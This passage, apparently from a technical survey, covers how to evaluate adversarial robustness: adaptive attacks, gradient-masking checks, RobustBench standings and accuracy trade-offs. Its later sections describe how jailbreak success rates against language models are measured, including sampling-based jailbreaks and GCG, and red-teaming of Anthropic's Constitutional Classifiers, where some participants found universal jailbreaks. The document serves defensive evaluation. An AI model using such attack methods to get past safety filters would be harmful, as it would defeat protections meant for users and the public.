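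For 48 of 49 classifiers, robust accuracy was lower under AutoAttack than in the original papers, and for 13 of them it was more than 10 points lower. For the remaining classifier, the two figures differed by 0.03 points. Its developers had evaluated it with a form of PGD that used 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

### Adaptive attacks

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test. Later attacks have beaten it, including one cited by Talluri that did so on 16 of 20 defended models. RobustBench, the public leaderboard built around AutoAttack, also lists each classifier's best known accuracy beside the AutoAttack figure, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes.

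*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works and limited only by the threat model. A fixed set of attacks is not tailored to the particular defence in this way. If the developer changes the defence, the evaluator has to design the adaptive attack again. The paper compares using this final attack to using test data in ordinary machine learning.

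By 2020 nearly every new defence paper included an attack described as adaptive, but the evaluations were often still too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one, though almost all had already been evaluated with adaptive attacks. The developers had often reused an attack designed against an earlier defence. The successful attacks were simpler than the developers' attacks and used only known tools, usually gradient steps on a better-chosen loss, but no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences.

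One of those defences was k-winners-take-all, in the third row of the table. In each layer of the network, it keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the input can change which values are kept, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient at one input is a poor guide to the output at nearby inputs. Its developers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy.

A detector is another component that a standard attack doesn't target. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) examined a defence that uses a detector to reject suspicious images. Its reported robust accuracy was 99%, but the original attack was designed only to fool the classifier. When they also optimised PGD to make the attacked image's internal features resemble those of a normal image from another class, robust accuracy fell below 12%.

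Language-model agents have begun to write adaptive attacks, which Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 could not be automated. Talluri cites a 2025 benchmark, AutoAdvExBench, on which one agent succeeded against 75% of exercise-style defences and 13% of those in real research code, while another succeeded against 54% and 21%. Agents have become much more capable since, so asking one to attack a new defence is now a sensible part of an evaluation. If the agent fails, the measured robust accuracy is still only an upper bound on the true value.

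The more unusual a classifier is, the more the attack needs to be adapted to it. AutoAttack lowered the previously reported robust accuracy by 3 points for the network of Mądry and colleagues, an ordinary architecture with adversarial training, and by 33.9 points for k-winners-take-all. Even with an ordinary network, Carlini and colleagues warn against testing only with the attack used in training, since the classifier may have adapted to that attack. Durgule's Fashion-MNIST results carry this risk because both training and testing used PGD-20 with the same relative step size.

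### Tests for gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when following the gradients fails to lead the attack to errors that exist within the perturbation budget, so the classifier looks robust when it isn't. Vanishing gradients and the discontinuities of k-winners-take-all cause it. Training on a single-step attack can also cause it, sometimes suddenly in the middle of a training run. Several tests that need little compute can reveal masking. Each compares two attacks, one of which has every advantage of the other, so if the weaker attack does better, the stronger one isn't working properly.

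Adding steps should not make an attack weaker, so if PGD-20 breaks fewer examples than FGSM at the same ε, the evaluator has probably made a mistake or chosen a bad step size. Carlini and colleagues also recommend doubling the number of steps to check that the attack has converged. If the success rate rises, it had not. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, gradient attacks usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, while gradient-free attacks may need over 100,000 queries. Passing the doubling test is only weak evidence that an attack is adequate, because PGD with a badly chosen step size also levels off, as Croce and Hein found, and so does an attack whose gradient is zero.

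Tang, Fan and Yezzi (2019), in *An Adaptive View of Adversarial Robustness from Test-time Smoothing Defense*, give an example of a failed check. They smoothed attacked photographs before classifying them, and varied the number of PGD steps from 1 to 100. As the steps increased, accuracy fell and then recovered, which they took to be a real property of smoothing defences. But they had apparently generated the attacked images against the network without smoothing, and applied the smoothing afterwards. More steps fitted the attack more closely to the unsmoothed network, which did not necessarily help against the smoothed one. An attacker who knew about the smoothing could include it in the gradient calculation, or at least stop at the number of steps where accuracy was lowest.

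Raising ε, the limit on how much the attack may change an image, should not help the defender, because every change allowed at a small ε is also allowed at a larger one. With no limit, any attack should eventually succeed on every example, even if it has to turn the image into one from another class. The one exception is a classifier that always gives the same answer, which the evaluator can recognize from its predictions on clean data.

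A gradient-free attack should not beat a gradient attack. In the table, Square Attack reduced k-winners-take-all to 20.44% robust accuracy, while the best gradient attack reduced it only to 32.34%, which is strong evidence of gradient masking. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the attacks on each example as well as in total, and looking closely at the examples that only the gradient-free attack broke. To check for masking, they also suggest two other attacks, both of which should do worse than a gradient attack on the defended classifier. One tries at least 10,000 random changes per example. The other makes adversarial examples for a similar undefended network and tests whether they also fool the defended one.

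A failed test shows that the attack is unreliable, but the classifier may still be robust. Square Attack also beat the gradient attacks on the certified MNIST network, whose robust accuracy is provably at least 93.32%. The gradient attacks were somewhat weak in this case, but the classifier was still robust. After a failed test, the evaluator should improve the attack and measure again.

### Testing the attack on a planted error

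The comparisons above can miss a problem when every attack is weak. The binarization test of Zimmermann and colleagues avoids this by giving the attack a problem with a known solution. For each test example, it works as follows:

1. Keep the whole network except its last layer.
2. Draw random points well inside the permitted set around the example, and one or more on its boundary.
3. Train a new two-class last layer that separates the inner points, including the original example, from the boundary points. Skip the example if perfect separation is impossible.
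4. Run the original attack on this new classifier, starting from the original example.

Each boundary point is a permitted change to the input that the new classifier puts in the other class, so an adversarial example certainly exists. The test score is the share of examples on which the attack finds one. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. They also run a random search with about as many queries as the attack. If random search does nearly as well, the planted error was too easy to find. The evaluator can make the task harder by using more inner points or by moving the decision boundary closer to the planted point.

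The test flagged eleven of thirteen published defences whose original evaluations were all too weak. Two of the eleven had not yet been broken. For one of these, the original attack scored 0.04 on the test. The code had left batch normalization, a layer that rescales values using statistics of the current batch, in a mode that let the classifier change during the attack. Fixing this and using 75 PGD steps instead of 20 raised the score to 1.0 and reduced the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less.

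The two misses had different causes. In one evaluation the attack was sound, but the code gave it the predicted label instead of the true one, so the attack sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The test cannot detect this error because the new classifier always classifies the original example correctly. For the other defence, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the task was too easy to be informative.

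Four of the stronger attacks that later broke these defences, including two components of AutoAttack, also failed the test. They had lowered robust accuracy a great deal, but a better attack could probably have lowered it further. Passing the test is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a trustworthy evaluation. None of the thirteen original evaluations was sound, so these cases cannot show how often the test fails a sound evaluation.

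Talluri's Auto-ART program automates some of these checks before the attacks that need the most compute. It warns of masking when it finds at least two of three signals: a large average gradient of the loss with respect to the input (which Talluri calls FOSC), a gap of more than 0.15 between attacks with and without access to the model, and gradients that change a lot when the input gets a little noise. On 12 CIFAR-10 set-ups known to have masking, the full screen detected 92%, or about 11. It detected 67% without FOSC, 83% without the comparison of attacks, and 75% with FOSC alone.

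These figures are probably optimistic, since Talluri chose the threshold for the gradient measure to reach 92% on the same 12 set-ups. The measure also misses one common kind of masking, in which the classifier's gradients have vanished. Its value is then near zero, far below the warning threshold of 0.1, so the screen catches the classifier only if both other signals flag it. The measure also flagged two of ten leaderboard classifiers, and one of these may be a false alarm. That classifier, trained with a fast form of adversarial training from 2020, shows little sign of masking in Croce and Hein's results. Gradient attacks beat Square Attack on it by about 10 points, and AutoAttack lowered its reported robust accuracy by less than 3 points. The screen can help decide where to look first, but a clean result does not make a weak attack acceptable.

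### Scoring every step

PGD tries a new version of the input at each step, but many programs score only the last one. The version at step 12 may fool the classifier when the final version, at step 20, does not, because a fixed step size can carry the input past a small region where the classifier errs. The program then counts the attack as a failure. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) calls this "silent success".

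Suppose that PGD-20 breaks 300 of the 900 initially correct images in the previous section's example at some point, but that 30 of those are correct again at the last step. Scoring the last step gives an attack success rate of 30% and a robust accuracy of 63%. The true results are 33.3% and 60%, because an attacker would keep the version of each image that worked.

Keeping the point with the highest loss, as APGD does, usually helps but does not fully solve this for cross-entropy. Suppose there are three classes, and one version of the input gets probabilities of 0.34 for the right class and 0.33 for each of the others. It is classified correctly with a loss of 1.08. Another version gets 0.45 for the right class and 0.55 for a wrong one, so it is misclassified, but its loss is only 0.80. Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss inconsistent, because even a perfect search for its maximum can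 miss an error. Checking the predicted class at every step and recording any success fixes this. The check adds almost no computation, because the program already computes the class scores to get the gradient.

### Curves instead of single points

A report should distinguish between two limits on an attack. The permitted perturbation size, ε, is part of the threat model. The attack budget is the effort spent on each example, measured in steps, restarts, queries or computing time. A success rate measured at one ε and one budget can hide large differences at other values of ε or other budgets.

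The table compares the earlier results for Durgule's networks at ε = 0.1 with results from the same attack at ε = 0.2. The comparison shows how much a second value of ε can add to the evaluation.

| Training | *R* at ε = 0.1 | ASR at ε = 0.1 | *R* at ε = 0.2 | ASR at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 72.98% | 15.2% | 8.35% | 90.3% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 75.26% | 10.9% | 68.24% | 19.2% |

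At ε = 0.1 the two networks look nearly interchangeable, but at ε = 0.2 they are almost 60 points apart in robust accuracy.

An attack that searches for the smallest successful change, such as FAB, gives the whole curve of success rate against ε in one run, because the evaluator can sort the examples by the size of the change each one needed. PGD needs a separate run for each ε. The evaluator should check the raw results first, since a success rate that falls as ε grows shows that the attack is faulty. The evaluator can then count each success at every larger ε too, because an adversarial example found at a small ε is still valid at a larger one.

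A curve of success rate against the number of attack steps shows whether the attack has stopped improving. If the evaluator records the first step at which each example is misclassified, as Durgule did for 3,000 initially correct images per network, a single run gives the success rate after each step from 1 to 20. If the curve is still rising at the end, the reported success rate depends partly on where the evaluator stopped. A low limit on gradient steps is hard to justify as part of a threat model because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, hardly any realistic attacker could compute 100 steps but not 1,000. A limit on queries can be realistic, for instance if a service locks an account after too many attempts.

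The report should state the norm and ε, whether the attack is targeted, the loss, the step size, the number of steps, restarts, queries and examples, and the rule for combining attacks. Reporting only "robust accuracy under PGD" leaves out nearly all of these details.

### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that can be meaningfully compared, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity. Their examples are jailbreaks, attempts to make a generative AI system comply with harmful requests.

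A published comparison of two jailbreak methods on the language model Llama 2 failed the first condition. One method, which varies the settings for sampling the model's answers, succeeded 89% of the time. The other, GCG, succeeded 31% of the time. But for each request, the sampling method produced eight answers at each of 49 settings, 392 in total, and picked the most promising one. GCG got one answer per request, after 500 steps of optimization. The 89% is therefore the success rate for the best of 392 attempts, and the 31% is the rate for a single attempt.

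If each attempt on an example succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in *K* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If each of *K* = 100 independent attempts succeeds with probability *p* = 2%, they all fail with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so at least one succeeds with probability 87%. The increase from 2% to 87% comes entirely from the number of attempts, since the system and the method are unchanged.

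The average success rate of one attempt is not enough to predict the success rate of 100 attempts, because some examples are easier to attack than others. The table compares three test sets that all have an average single-attempt success rate of 2%.

| How the 2% arises | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every example has a 2% chance | 2% | 18.3% | 86.7% |
| Half have a 4% chance, half cannot be broken | 2% | 16.8% | 49.2% |
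| 2% of examples always break, the rest never do | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The highest possible result for an average of 2% is 87%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw the same effect in an experiment with 100 harmful requests. When they made the model's sampling more random, the success rate of a single attempt stayed around 20% at all but the highest settings, but the rate for the best of 49 attempts rose because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. On another set of 160 requests, asking each unmodified question 50 times with very random sampling succeeded for 83% of them.

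The first condition applies in full to classifiers, because success rates with different denominators, values of ε or numbers of restarts estimate different quantities. The formula for repeated attempts also applies, but *p* has to be redefined. An ordinary classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, so resubmitting an attacked image gains nothing, and *p* becomes the probability that a random start of the attack leads to an error on that example. An evaluator who gives one classifier a single start and another ten repeats the mistake in the jailbreak comparison. The rate can also vary a little between runs with the same number of starts. If the classifier is itself random, both resubmitting an image and restarting the attack give another chance of an error. For such classifiers, Croce and Hein average each gradient over 20 computations so that noise is less likely to misdirect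 the attack.

Robust accuracy covers every permitted change by definition, so additional restarts bring the estimate closer to the true value. In jailbreaking, however, success in one attempt and success in any of 392 attempts are different quantities, and both are legitimate measures. The same is true for a classifier whose threat model limits the number of attempts.

The second condition carries over only in part. Someone has to decide whether a generative system's answer is harmful, and that judge, often another model, makes mistakes. If the judge recognizes a share TPR of the real successes and wrongly accepts a share FPR of the failures, a true success rate α appears on average as

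$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50%. The judge is right about 80% of the answers from each, but it makes different kinds of mistakes on them, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%. Evaluating a classifier requires no such judge, because the evaluator can compare the predicted class with the label. Their criticism of the test questions also applies mainly to generative systems. They found that complying with only one of ten supposedly harmful requests about politics in a published set would clearly violate the policy it was meant to test. The closest equivalent for classifiers is a wrong label, which an attack can create.

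### Attacks that change the true label

If an attack turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" is correct. An evaluator who keeps the label "cat" will wrongly count the attack as a success. The measured attack success rate is then no longer a lower bound on the classifier's real vulnerability. It may be too high because of these false successes, or too low because the attack missed real ones.

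For images, ε is usually kept small so that the attack doesn't change what the image shows, but how small it must be depends on the data. Carlini and colleagues note that people can often still read MNIST digits when every pixel may change by 0.3, while a change of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognizable. The standard ε for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.03. They also report that half of all MNIST digits have an image of a different digit at an ℓ2 distance of less than 9. The image halfway between two such digits is less than 4.5 from each, which is consistent with the distance at which Mądry and colleagues expected people to become confused.

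Before running any attack, an evaluator can check ε without human judgement by searching the test set for pairs of images that have different labels and differ by at most 2ε in every pixel. The image halfway between such a pair is within ε of both. The classifier can give it only one label, so it must fail on at least one of the pair. If there are many such pairs, no classifier can have high robust accuracy at that ε. Finding none is only weak evidence that ε is small enough, because a changed image can be ambiguous without being close to another test image.

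The more direct check is to have people label a random sample of the successful attacks without seeing the original label or the classifier's answer. They should also label some unaltered examples, mixed in with the attacks, to show how often they disagree with the original labels anyway. Suppose the attack broke 300 of 900 images, and the true label had changed in 10% of the sampled successes. About 30 of the 300 would then be invalid, which lowers the attack success rate from 33.3% to about 30% (270/900). The corrected rate is again a lower bound, apart from sampling error, because an attack required to preserve the true label might still have broken some of those 30 images. An evaluator comparing classifiers should check a sample for each one, because an attack that changes more true labels on one classifier than on another affects the comparison in the same way as the uneven judge.

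Text has no simple equivalent of ε. Replacing one word in a film review can reverse its meaning, and a word that is a synonym in one sentence may not be in the next. The evaluator can design the task so that the label cannot change, as Howe and colleagues did with the password check, or read a sample of the altered texts to check that their labels still hold. Carlini and colleagues observe that in malware detection the size of the change is irrelevant as long as the altered file still behaves maliciously. An evaluator can partly automate this check by running each altered file in isolation, and count only the files that still behave maliciously.

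## Comparing two classifiers on all three numbers

Suppose an evaluator runs the same attack, with the same ε and budget, on two classifiers and gets these results:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 54% | 40% |
| B | 70% | 49% | 30% |

B has a lower attack success rate than A (30% vs. 40%), but its clean accuracy (70% vs. 90%) and robust accuracy (49% vs. 54%) are also lower. Out of 1,000 test examples, A classifies 900 correctly before the attack and 540 after it, while B goes from 700 to 490. Attack success rate is calculated only over examples classified correctly before the attack, so B's 300 initial errors don't raise it.

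Reversals also occur among published classifiers. On 2 April 2026, the CIFAR-10 leaderboard of RobustBench included a small network with 44.73% clean and 32.64% robust accuracy, and an ensemble with 95.23% clean and 68.06% robust accuracy. Their attack success rates were 27.0% and 28.5%, so choosing by that rate alone would favor the small network, which misclassifies more than half of the unaltered photographs.

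Clean accuracy is the right number for choosing a classifier that nobody will attack, and robust accuracy is the right one if an attacker works on every input. Attack success rate shows how stable the correct answers are under attack. Djilani and colleagues compare models by a version of this rate, but the rate is a poor guide to which model to use because it ignores inputs that the model got wrong before any attack.

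### Natural error and boundary error

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, the paper that introduced TRADES, splits robust error into two parts:

$$\underbrace{1-R}_{\text{robust error}}=\underbrace{1-C}_{\text{natural error}}+\underbrace{C-R}_{\text{boundary error}}$$

Natural error is the share of unaltered examples that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that a permitted change can push across its decision boundary. Boundary error equals *B*/*N*, and dividing it by *C* gives the attack success rate. Classifier A has 10% natural error and 36% boundary error, which add up to a robust error of 46%. Classifier B has 30% natural error and 21% boundary error, for a robust error of 51%.

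Boundary error alone is no better than attack success rate for choosing a classifier. The paper's toy problem shows this. Its inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the label switches after every interval of length ε. A classifier that labels every number correctly has no natural error, but its boundary error is 100% because every number is within ε of one with the other label. A classifier that labels every number positive has 50% natural error and no boundary error, so its robust error is half that of the first.

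TRADES turns the split into a training objective:

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f(x),y\big)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{x'}L\big(f(x),f(x')\big)\Big]$$

The first term compares the prediction on the unaltered input *x* with the label *y*. The second compares the prediction on *x* with the prediction on an altered input *x′*, which the trainer finds with PGD. Because the second term does not use the label, it penalizes a classifier for changing its prediction even if the original prediction was wrong. The weight 1/λ balances the two terms. In the toy problem, a very small weight gives the classifier that follows the pattern, and a very large weight gives the one that always predicts the same class.

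### Whether the two accuracies have to conflict

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argue that this loss can be unavoidable no matter how much training data is available, and they prove it for an artificial two-class problem.

Each input in that problem has one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals the label, +1 or −1, in 95% of cases and its opposite in the other 5%. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each random noise with a standard deviation of 1 plus a shift of 0.03 towards the label. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label. But averaging all 10,000 keeps the shift at 0.03 and reduces the standard deviation to 0.01, so the sign of the average matches the label more than 99% of the time.

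An attacker who can move every feature by up to 0.06 can turn each weak feature's shift of 0.03 towards the label into a shift of 0.03 away from it. The average of the weak features is then wrong more than 99% of the time, while the strong feature hardly changes. A classifier that uses only the strong feature therefore has 95% clean and 95% robust accuracy, and one that uses only the weak features has over 99% clean and under 1% robust accuracy.

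No classifier can combine the advantages of both. One with 99% clean accuracy must be right on at least four fifths of the 5% of inputs whose strong feature is misleading, and to do that it has to follow their weak features. The attacker can take any input with a correct strong feature and reverse its weak features, which makes it look just like a misleading input from the other class. The classifier will then usually follow the weak features and predict the wrong label. The full proof shows that its robust accuracy is at most 19%. In general, a classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most 19δ, so at 96% clean accuracy the limit is 76%.

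The conflict between clean and robust accuracy here comes from the data and the threat model, so it need not exist in every problem. In Tsipras and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training raised clean accuracy when they trained on few examples, especially on handwritten digits, because the attacked examples worked as extra training data. It lowered clean accuracy when they used the full datasets.

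*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives the main theoretical reply. It studies robust self-training, in which an ordinary model labels a large set of unlabelled inputs and a second model is then trained robustly on both these and the original data. The paper proves that this removes the trade-off in linear regression without noise. The two proofs are compatible because noiseless regression has a solution that is both accurate and robust, though it is hard to find with limited data, while the problem Tsipras and colleagues studied has no such solution.

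For photographs, the evidence at least partly favors the more hopeful view. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) lists the best CIFAR-10 classifiers of its time. The leader without external data had 85.29% clean and 57.14% robust accuracy. Training a network of the same design with external data raised these to 91.10% and 65.87%. By April 2026 the leader had 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy was only 1.1 points below the 94.78% of the ordinary network on the same leaderboard, although Bunzel's comparison with matched designs suggests that an ordinary network as large as the leader might score higher. Limited data and weaker methods evidently caused much of the clean accuracy loss in early adversarial training. It is still unclear whether the rest is avoidable.

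### Dominance and trade-off curves

One classifier dominates another if it is at least as good on both clean and robust accuracy and better on at least one. In the opening example, A dominates B, so B is the worse choice however often attacks occur. Attack success rate can't change this, because it can be calculated from the two accuracies.

The TRADES paper reports that the network of Mądry and colleagues has 87.30% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 47.04% robust accuracy under PGD-20. TRADES with a weight of 1 scored 88.64% and 49.14%, so it dominates that network. With a weight of 6, TRADES scored 84.92% and 56.61%. This is a much larger gain in robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy is 2.38 points lower than the Mądry network's, so neither of these two classifiers dominates the other.

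A single pair of scores can make a method look better or worse than it is, because the developer chose one setting out of many. It is more informative to train the method at several settings and plot clean accuracy against robust accuracy. The same paper did this for a smaller network, ResNet-18:

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) | Boundary error | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
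| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 64.78% | 70.9% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% | 51.85% | 57.9% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 42.33% | 48.6% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 37.00% | 43.4% |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% | 32.65% | 39.4% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 31.08% | 38.0% |

The first step lowers clean accuracy by 1.75 points and raises robust accuracy by 11.18, while the last step lowers clean accuracy by 1.18 points and raises robust accuracy by only 0.39. Attack success rate falls another 1.4 points in the last step, which makes that step look more worthwhile than it is. On MNIST, the same range of weights (0.1 to 5) lowers clean accuracy by 0.25 points and raises robust accuracy by 4.56, so the steepness of the trade-off depends heavily on the task.

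To compare two methods, the evaluator draws a curve for each, using the same network design, training data and attack. If one curve is above the other everywhere, that method is better. If they cross, the better choice depends on how much clean accuracy the user needs. *SynBench* (2022) scores pretrained image models by comparing the area under each model's curve with the area under a theoretical reference curve for idealized data. A single score makes it easier to rank many models, but the area includes settings nobody would use, and two curves that cross can have the same area.

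The attack has to be strong at every point on the curve. Talluri cites a 2025 finding that TRADES masks gradients at some settings of the weight, batch size and learning rate. If so, a weak attack could overstate robust accuracy at some points more than at others. For the larger TRADES network with a weight of 6, robust accuracy was 53.08% under AutoAttack, about 3.5 points lower than under PGD-20.

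### The RobustBench standings

RobustBench ranks classifiers by their best known robust accuracy. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, invited outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks so that developers would not simply fit their defences to AutoAttack. These are some of the 99 CIFAR-10 entries at 8/255 on 2 April 2026, with attack success rates calculated from the best known attack:

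| Rank | Classifier | Clean | Robust, AutoAttack | Robust, best known | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large network, 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% | 21.3% |
| 2 | The same network with MeanSparse added | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% | 21.9% |
| 6 | MixedNUTS, an ensemble | 95.19% | 70.08% | 69.71% | 26.8% |
| 8 | Adaptive smoothing, an ensemble | 95.23% | 68.06% | 68.06% | 28.5% |
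| 79 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% | 49.5% |
| 92 | Small network with provable robustness | 44.73% | 32.64% | 32.64% | 27.0% |
| 99 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 100% |

Only the first, sixth and eighth of the 99 entries are undominated, and every other classifier is worse on both clean and robust accuracy than at least one of these three. The two ensembles combine a robust network with another network, and both have higher clean accuracy than the ordinary network. About three quarters of the leader's robust error is boundary error, meaning correct answers that an attacker can still change.

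The second entry scored highest under AutoAttack, at 75.28%, but a version of APGD adapted to its design lowered that to 73.10%. An entry based on neural differential equations fell from 71.28% to 64.20%, which moved it from fourth place to sixteenth. A lead of a point or two under a standard attack is therefore weak evidence that one unusual classifier is more robust than another. The order may also differ under other threat models. Talluri reports a 23.5-point gap between leading models' average and worst-case robustness across several kinds of permitted change.

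High accuracy on CIFAR-10 does not mean that harder tasks are nearly solved. On CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes, the top classifier on RobustBench had 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy on 3 April 2026.

Many of the top entries owe part of their lead to extra training data. The leader trained on 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times as many as the 50,000 in CIFAR-10's training set. In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that sets this large naturally contain near-duplicates of the test images, so the leaderboard may overstate how robust the classifiers are on new images. They compared images by their features, the internal values a network computes from them, and found that the synthetic images were much more similar to the test set than the original training images were. The test images with the closest matches also benefited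 the most. Training on roughly the 1% of synthetic images most similar to the test set could give about as much robustness as training on all of them.

These findings also have a less worrying explanation. A good image generator should produce close matches to any photographs of the same kind, including ones nobody has taken yet, so the gains would carry over to new images. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) lends this some support. It sorted six million synthetic images into ten groups by how real they looked to a trained discriminator, then trained a network on each group together with the CIFAR-10 training images. Robust accuracy was up to 4 points higher with the most realistic group than with the least realistic. The sorting measured closeness to real images in general, not to particular test images.

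A newly collected test set would help distinguish the two explanations. If the leaders kept their advantage on it, the similarity would be a sign of good training data. Until then, an evaluator comparing training methods should choose entries that used similar data. The ninth and tenth entries, for instance, used the same network design and 20 million synthetic images each. The ninth scored 92.16% clean accuracy and 67.73% robust accuracy, and the tenth scored 92.44% and 67.31%. These differences are small enough that another training seed might reverse them.

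### Weighting by how often attacks happen

When neither classifier dominates, the choice depends on how they will be used. Suppose attackers alter a share *q* of all inputs, picked at random, and do as well as the evaluator's attack. The expected accuracy is then

$$(1-q)\,C+qR=C-q\,(C-R)$$

If attackers alter a fraction *q* of inputs, a classifier's expected accuracy is its clean accuracy minus *q* times its boundary error, which is the gap between clean and robust accuracy. Suppose one classifier has 94% clean and 60% robust accuracy, and another has 86% and 68%. The first is 8 points better on clean inputs and 8 points worse on attacked ones, so both have an expected accuracy of 77% when *q* = 0.5. If attackers alter only 1% of inputs, the first has an expected accuracy of 93.7% and the second 85.8%.

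In general, if one classifier leads by Δ*C* in clean accuracy and the other by Δ*R* in robust accuracy, the break-even share is

$$q^*=\frac{\Delta C}{\Delta C+\Delta R}$$

For the first and sixth entries on RobustBench, the break-even value of *q* is 1.51/(1.51 + 4.00), or about 27%. MixedNUTS, the sixth entry, would be the better choice when *q* is lower, and the first entry when it is higher. In the table of TRADES weights, the lowest weight is best when *q* is under about 14%, and the highest only when *q* is over 75%. Attackers supply three quarters of the inputs in very few systems, so the most robust setting would rarely be the best choice on this measure.

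But this calculation counts all errors equally, and an error caused by an attacker may do far more harm than an ordinary one. If it does *k* times as much, the break-even share becomes Δ*C*/(Δ*C* + *k*Δ*R*). With *k* = 100, the break-even share in the example with 8-point differences falls from 50% to about 1%. A small error in estimating *k* or *q* can then change which classifier looks better, so it helps to try a range of plausible values for both.

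Attackers also don't pick inputs at random. A spammer can write ten different messages and needs only one to get through. If each is as hard to attack as a random test example, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.60¹⁰ = 99.4% against the first classifier and 1 − 0.68¹⁰ = 97.9% against the second. The 8-point lead in robust accuracy then lowers the spammer's chance of success by only 1.5 points. Attackers may also concentrate on the class that is easiest to break, which an average over all classes hides. *q* can also change in response to the defence, because attackers may give up on a strong classifier or attack a weak one more often. The formula is most reliable when attacks are frequent, varied and spread widely over the inputs, and least reliable when an attacker needs only one success.

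### False alarms and misses in filters

A filter is a classifier that decides whether to block something. On unaltered inputs, it can raise a false alarm by blocking something harmless, or miss something harmful and let it through. Clean accuracy counts both errors equally. If 10 of 10,000 requests are harmful, a filter that blocks nothing has 99.9% clean accuracy. A filter that catches 8 of the 10 but wrongly blocks 50 harmless requests scores lower, at 99.48%.

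An attacker usually wants a harmful request to get through and has no reason to disguise a harmless one. An evaluator should therefore compute attack success over harmful requests and report it next to the false-alarm rate on harmless ones. A filter typically gives each request a score and blocks those above a threshold, so a developer can reduce attack success by lowering the threshold, which also blocks more harmless requests. To compare two filters fairly, the evaluator sets their thresholds to give the same false-alarm rate, or compares their curves of attack success against false-alarm rate across all thresholds.

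Anthropic, for example, has deployed Constitutional Classifiers to guard its Claude language models. They check users' requests and the models' answers for dangerous content, such as help with making chemical weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples written to fit a list of permitted and forbidden content, and on automatically generated attacks.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to break. None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a field. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which made it impractical.

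For the next version, Sharma and colleagues set limits on false alarms, then chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits. On a large set of artificial attacks, the success rate was 86% against Claude alone and 4.4% with the filters, while refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which announced this work, adds that the rise was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, where it meant about 19 extra refusals. False alarms increased more for harmless questions about chemistry, so the average understates the effect on users who ask them.

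The 4.4% comes from attacks prepared in advance. When Anthropic opened a demonstration to the public, four participants got past all eight levels within a week, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Reusing old attacks can also bias a comparison between two filters. Sharma and colleagues found that an improved filter did better than the prototype on attacks collected from the prototype's testers, while refusing about 1.74% of traffic, but they caution that the attacks were not aimed at the improved filter. A fair test would attack each filter with similar effort.

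*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four later systems. It reports the number of serious vulnerabilities human testers found per thousand attempts, rather than an attack success rate. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight harmful questions.

| System | Vulnerabilities found | Per thousand attempts | Traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
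|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous design | 13 in 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two filters in sequence | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Production system | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

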